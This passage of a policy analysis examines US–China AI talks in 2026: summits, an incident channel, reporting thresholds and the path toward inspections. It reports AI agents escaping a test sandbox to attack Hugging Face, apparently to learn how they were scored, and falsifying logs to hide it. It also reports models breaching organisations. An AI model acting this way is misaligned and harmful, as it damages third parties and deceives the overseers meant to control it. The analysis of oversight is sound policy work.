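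The July incident was a real loss of control. From 11 to 13 July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. The agents also falsified logs to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster.

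Anthropic then said on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Australia also said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal.

None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone, and they did far less damage than the week-long blackout in the earlier example. If they raised leaders' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 7, a treaty would be worth 6 to a state on the baseline figures, while its drawbacks would still total 9. So even someone who accepts the shock argument should have expected only some movement towards a verification treaty in 2026.

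| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Diplomacy and trade controls |
|---|---|---|
| April | British report on Mythos Preview | |
| 14–15 May | | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to start government talks on AI |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible | |
| 21 July | | Reuters reports that AI talks are planned for September |
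| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three breaches | |
| 20 September | | Trade negotiators discuss AI in New York |
| 24 September | | Xi visits the White House |
| 25 September | | The White House announces a dialogue and an incident channel |
| 10 November | | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the dialogue in a speech |
| 16 November | | Washington tightens its chip controls |
| 19 November | | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

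### Two accounts of each meeting

After the Beijing summit in May, the White House publicized business deals and the Chinese government a doctrine of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". The two governments' accounts of their AI talks have been similarly ambiguous.

The White House said in its September fact sheet that the two countries had established a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", which would next meet by November. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they had also agreed on a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, but Beijing's statement said only that it valued Washington's use of the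 term, and called the talks the China–US AI Dialogue.

The leaders also wanted different things from the talks. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Earlier that day, Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) takes this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

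On 10 November, Bessent gave the National Committee on US–China Relations the fullest American description of the dialogue. He said the two sides expected to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said they were establishing the incident channel, so it was apparently not yet working more than six weeks after the White House announced it.

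Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither government put this in a written statement. In Xinhua's account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer communication on AI safety and repeated that AI must stay under human control, but the account doesn't mention military decisions.

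Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Then he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would require a person to take part whenever a drone chose a target, while the second would let drones choose targets by themselves for weeks once a person had ordered the offensive.

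Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the second version. In September, the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies. On the day Bessent spoke, American diplomats in Geneva were still resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

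The understanding that Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but both leaders endorsed it. The Shenzhen version covers more, but the only source for it is an interview with one American official, and neither understanding can be verified.

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. Bessent said before the trip that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Both leaders did discuss AI there, but neither government seems to have announced a separate meeting of officials or published any results. The Korea Times suggested in September that the promised "exchange" would be the leaders' meeting itself, and this is probably what happened. If so, the first round produced an unwritten understanding about armies and, according to the Chinese account, a promise by both sides to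 cooperate more on AI.

### Whether the incidents caused the talks

The attack on Hugging Face cannot explain why the talks happened, because Trump and Xi agreed to them at a summit in May, two months before the attack. In a toast there on 14 May, Trump invited Xi to visit on 24 September, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua CISS, a university institute in Beijing, confirms that the leaders agreed at the summit to start government talks on AI. Reuters reported the plan for September talks one day after OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably to blame for the attack. By then, four sources could say that Bessent would lead the American side, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), so the planning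 had almost certainly started earlier.

Mythos is a better candidate for what prompted the talks, since it appeared shortly before the May summit. Bessent said then that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" away from the most powerful models. Governments afraid of misuse could be expected to make this kind of agreement. But the two governments had already held official talks on AI in 2024, before Mythos existed, and Fudan CGAIG, a research centre in Shanghai, describes the 2026 talks as a restart.

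Officials and commentators also gave reasons for the talks that had nothing to do with the incidents. Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and he doubted there would be any discussion if China were leading. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Each explanation flatters the side that gives it. Xi's wish to keep AI under human control also predates the incidents, as it was part of the initiative he announced in 2023.

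The incidents may have changed the subject of the talks. In May, Bessent talked about keeping powerful models from criminals. Agents then attacked targets that nobody had chosen for them, and in September the American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Such a system is meant for attacks like these, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on it in the meetings before the summit. However, no official on either side seems to have named the July attack as the reason, and governments also tend to agree on hotlines when they can agree on little else.

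The talks were also part of a large trade negotiation. In September, the two sides agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China planned to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. They discussed fentanyl ingredients and rare earths, and the United States welcomed two pandas for the Atlanta zoo, according to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The same people handled AI and trade. In New York on 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held economic talks and then "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to the closing sentence of China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

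The one clear advantage of this arrangement is that trade negotiators meet often. Fudan CGAIG expects it to pull the AI talks towards export controls. It could also make them vulnerable to disputes over other issues. In 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless the two governments extend it.

A more basic reason not to infer much from the September agreement is that a country can join an incident channel without giving up racing. That makes g zero in the earlier inequality, and the country reveals only what it chooses to report. If the loss from reporting is 0.1 on the baseline scale, the channel is worth joining if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The treaty in the same example would have to lower it by more than nine percentage points. Two governments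 that were only slightly worried would agree to a channel, and they might have done so without any incidents.

### What did not change

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry and governments to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Within two days, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that he said after the summit that the United States would not put on the brakes.

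In September, Beijing also rejected calls to slow down, which is hard to reconcile with April reports that Chinese diplomats had suggested a pause. Chinese officials may disagree with one another. Beijing's response may also depend on who proposes the slowdown, since one proposed by the leading American companies would leave them in the lead. Tong Zhao's account of Chinese thinking would explain this reaction, but so would the simpler possibility that Beijing expects to catch up.

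Trump briefly sounded more flexible in November. On his way back from Shenzhen, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and on 20 November he told reporters that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He has not explained what these are. He also said that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and that "whoever wins SI wins". At the summit, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) treats the two leaders' positions as opposites, although Xi had not proposed a binding limit either.

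In the six months or so before the May summit, Washington eased its restrictions on the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, and China suspended its own controls on rare earths until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips again, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Beijing objected and threatened countermeasures. Bessent said Chinese firms were ordering few H200s anyway because they were trying to develop their own chips.

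In 2026 Washington treated chips as a matter of trade and security, and does not appear to have offered them in exchange for concessions on AI safety. Further easing of chip controls looks unlikely for now. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter controls from January.

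No public account of the talks mentions inspection. The Trump administration has reportedly proposed that the United States and China visit some of each other's nuclear sites, but does not seem to have proposed the same for data centres.

The incidents also gave American officials new reasons to distrust China. The administration pressured Anthropic to shut off two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, the Washington Examiner reported. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who is also the chief negotiator with China, said in his CNBC interview that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models" and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. But agents from an American laboratory had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier. If Bessent could conclude from the events of 2026 that American laboratories should stay ahead, a larger accident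 might also speed up the AI race.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He argues that both still have reason to race, because the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The Shenzhen meeting supports his view so far, since it added only an unwritten understanding. But he was describing relations after a few minor incidents, and his assessment might not hold after a serious accident.

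American opinion may also be shifting. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, had argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should threaten to sabotage each other's projects. On 22 November, he published an essay warning that people might not keep control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. This is a small sign, because she is only one member and her party does not hold the White House.

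### What the channel would need

Neither government has said which incidents the channel covers or what a warning must contain. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it, and both would need technical staff to run the channel.

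The Hugging Face attack shows why domestic reporting has to come first. It began on 11 July, and OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, Chinese investigators would have spent those nine days looking at a coordinated attack from American servers. Washington could not have told them the attack was an accident, even over a perfect hotline, because it would not have known. Beijing could still have used the hotline to ask, which might have been enough to stop it from retaliating.

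The choice of threshold would decide which of the year's incidents the channel covered. Triolo expects a warning to be required when an agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. That would have included the incident at Hugging Face, an American company, but not the one involving the Australian health portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. By that standard, Washington might not have had to report anything in 2026. A low threshold would produce a steady flow of minor reports, which would give staff practice but could make them overlook an important one. With a high threshold, officials might speak to each other for the first time during a crisis.

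The Chinese scholar Liu Chong has proposed that the two countries agree on shared risk levels instead of red lines. A red line is a point that no AI system may cross, so agreeing on one means deciding what is forbidden and what happens to a country that allows it. A scale of risk levels only requires the two sides to use the same words for the same degree of danger. Nuclear regulators have such a scale, on which Chernobyl and Fukushima both received the highest rating. The two governments could, for example, rate an agent reaching one outside computer as level 2 and an agent copying itself to many as level 5, and require a call within a day for any incident at level 3 or above.

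Levels would probably be easier for Beijing to accept, because they describe a danger without obliging anyone to stop. Their weakness is that a laboratory whose model had reached the top of the scale could keep working as long as its government made the call. Triolo has said a first meeting might try to settle even simpler terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

Secrecy would limit what either side reported. A useful warning has to describe what the model did and which safeguards failed, and a rival could use both facts. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A government might also prefer to say nothing, as the Soviet Union did when it hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak for 13 years. An AI accident inside a single Chinese or American laboratory could be even easier to hide. The 1986 convention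 on nuclear accidents legally requires governments to warn their neighbours, but the published terms of the AI channel include no such duty.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes deliberate attacks from research accidents, and says that both leaders should be told quickly about any incident involving the systems that control nuclear weapons. A government that had ordered an attack would not report it. It might use the channel to claim that its AI agents had escaped, and the other side could not check whether this was true.

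### From a hotline to inspectors

Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, but American inspectors did not enter Soviet missile bases under a treaty until 1988. That change owed much more to a new Soviet leader than to the hotline. Judging by that record, a communication channel does not prevent verification, but governments can keep one for decades without agreeing to inspections.

It could still help. If both countries made their companies report incidents, each would have an agency that knew what its laboratories were doing, which a treaty would require. The technical staff on each side would get to know each other, as Chinese and American arms control specialists did in the 1990s. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could go further, with each government running the same test on its own models and telling the other the result. Neither would have to believe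 the other, but they would be arguing about the same measurement, and inspectors could later check it.

A serious accident may be the easiest occasion for a country to admit foreign experts for the first time. The country harmed would want to know whether it had been attacked, and the country whose model was responsible might let a few foreign experts read the logs to show that it hadn't ordered an attack. The Soviet Union let the world's nuclear experts question its account of Chernobyl in 1986 because it similarly needed them to believe it. Liu Chong's incident levels could make this routine if the two governments agreed to jointly investigate any incident above a certain level.

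Washington is currently more likely than Beijing to say openly that it does not want the talks to lead to inspections, since Kratsios has already ruled out any move towards global governance. Beijing has called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), but has not said that it leads to inspections. A first sign of progress would be a published definition of an incident, which would not require either government to open its facilities to inspectors.
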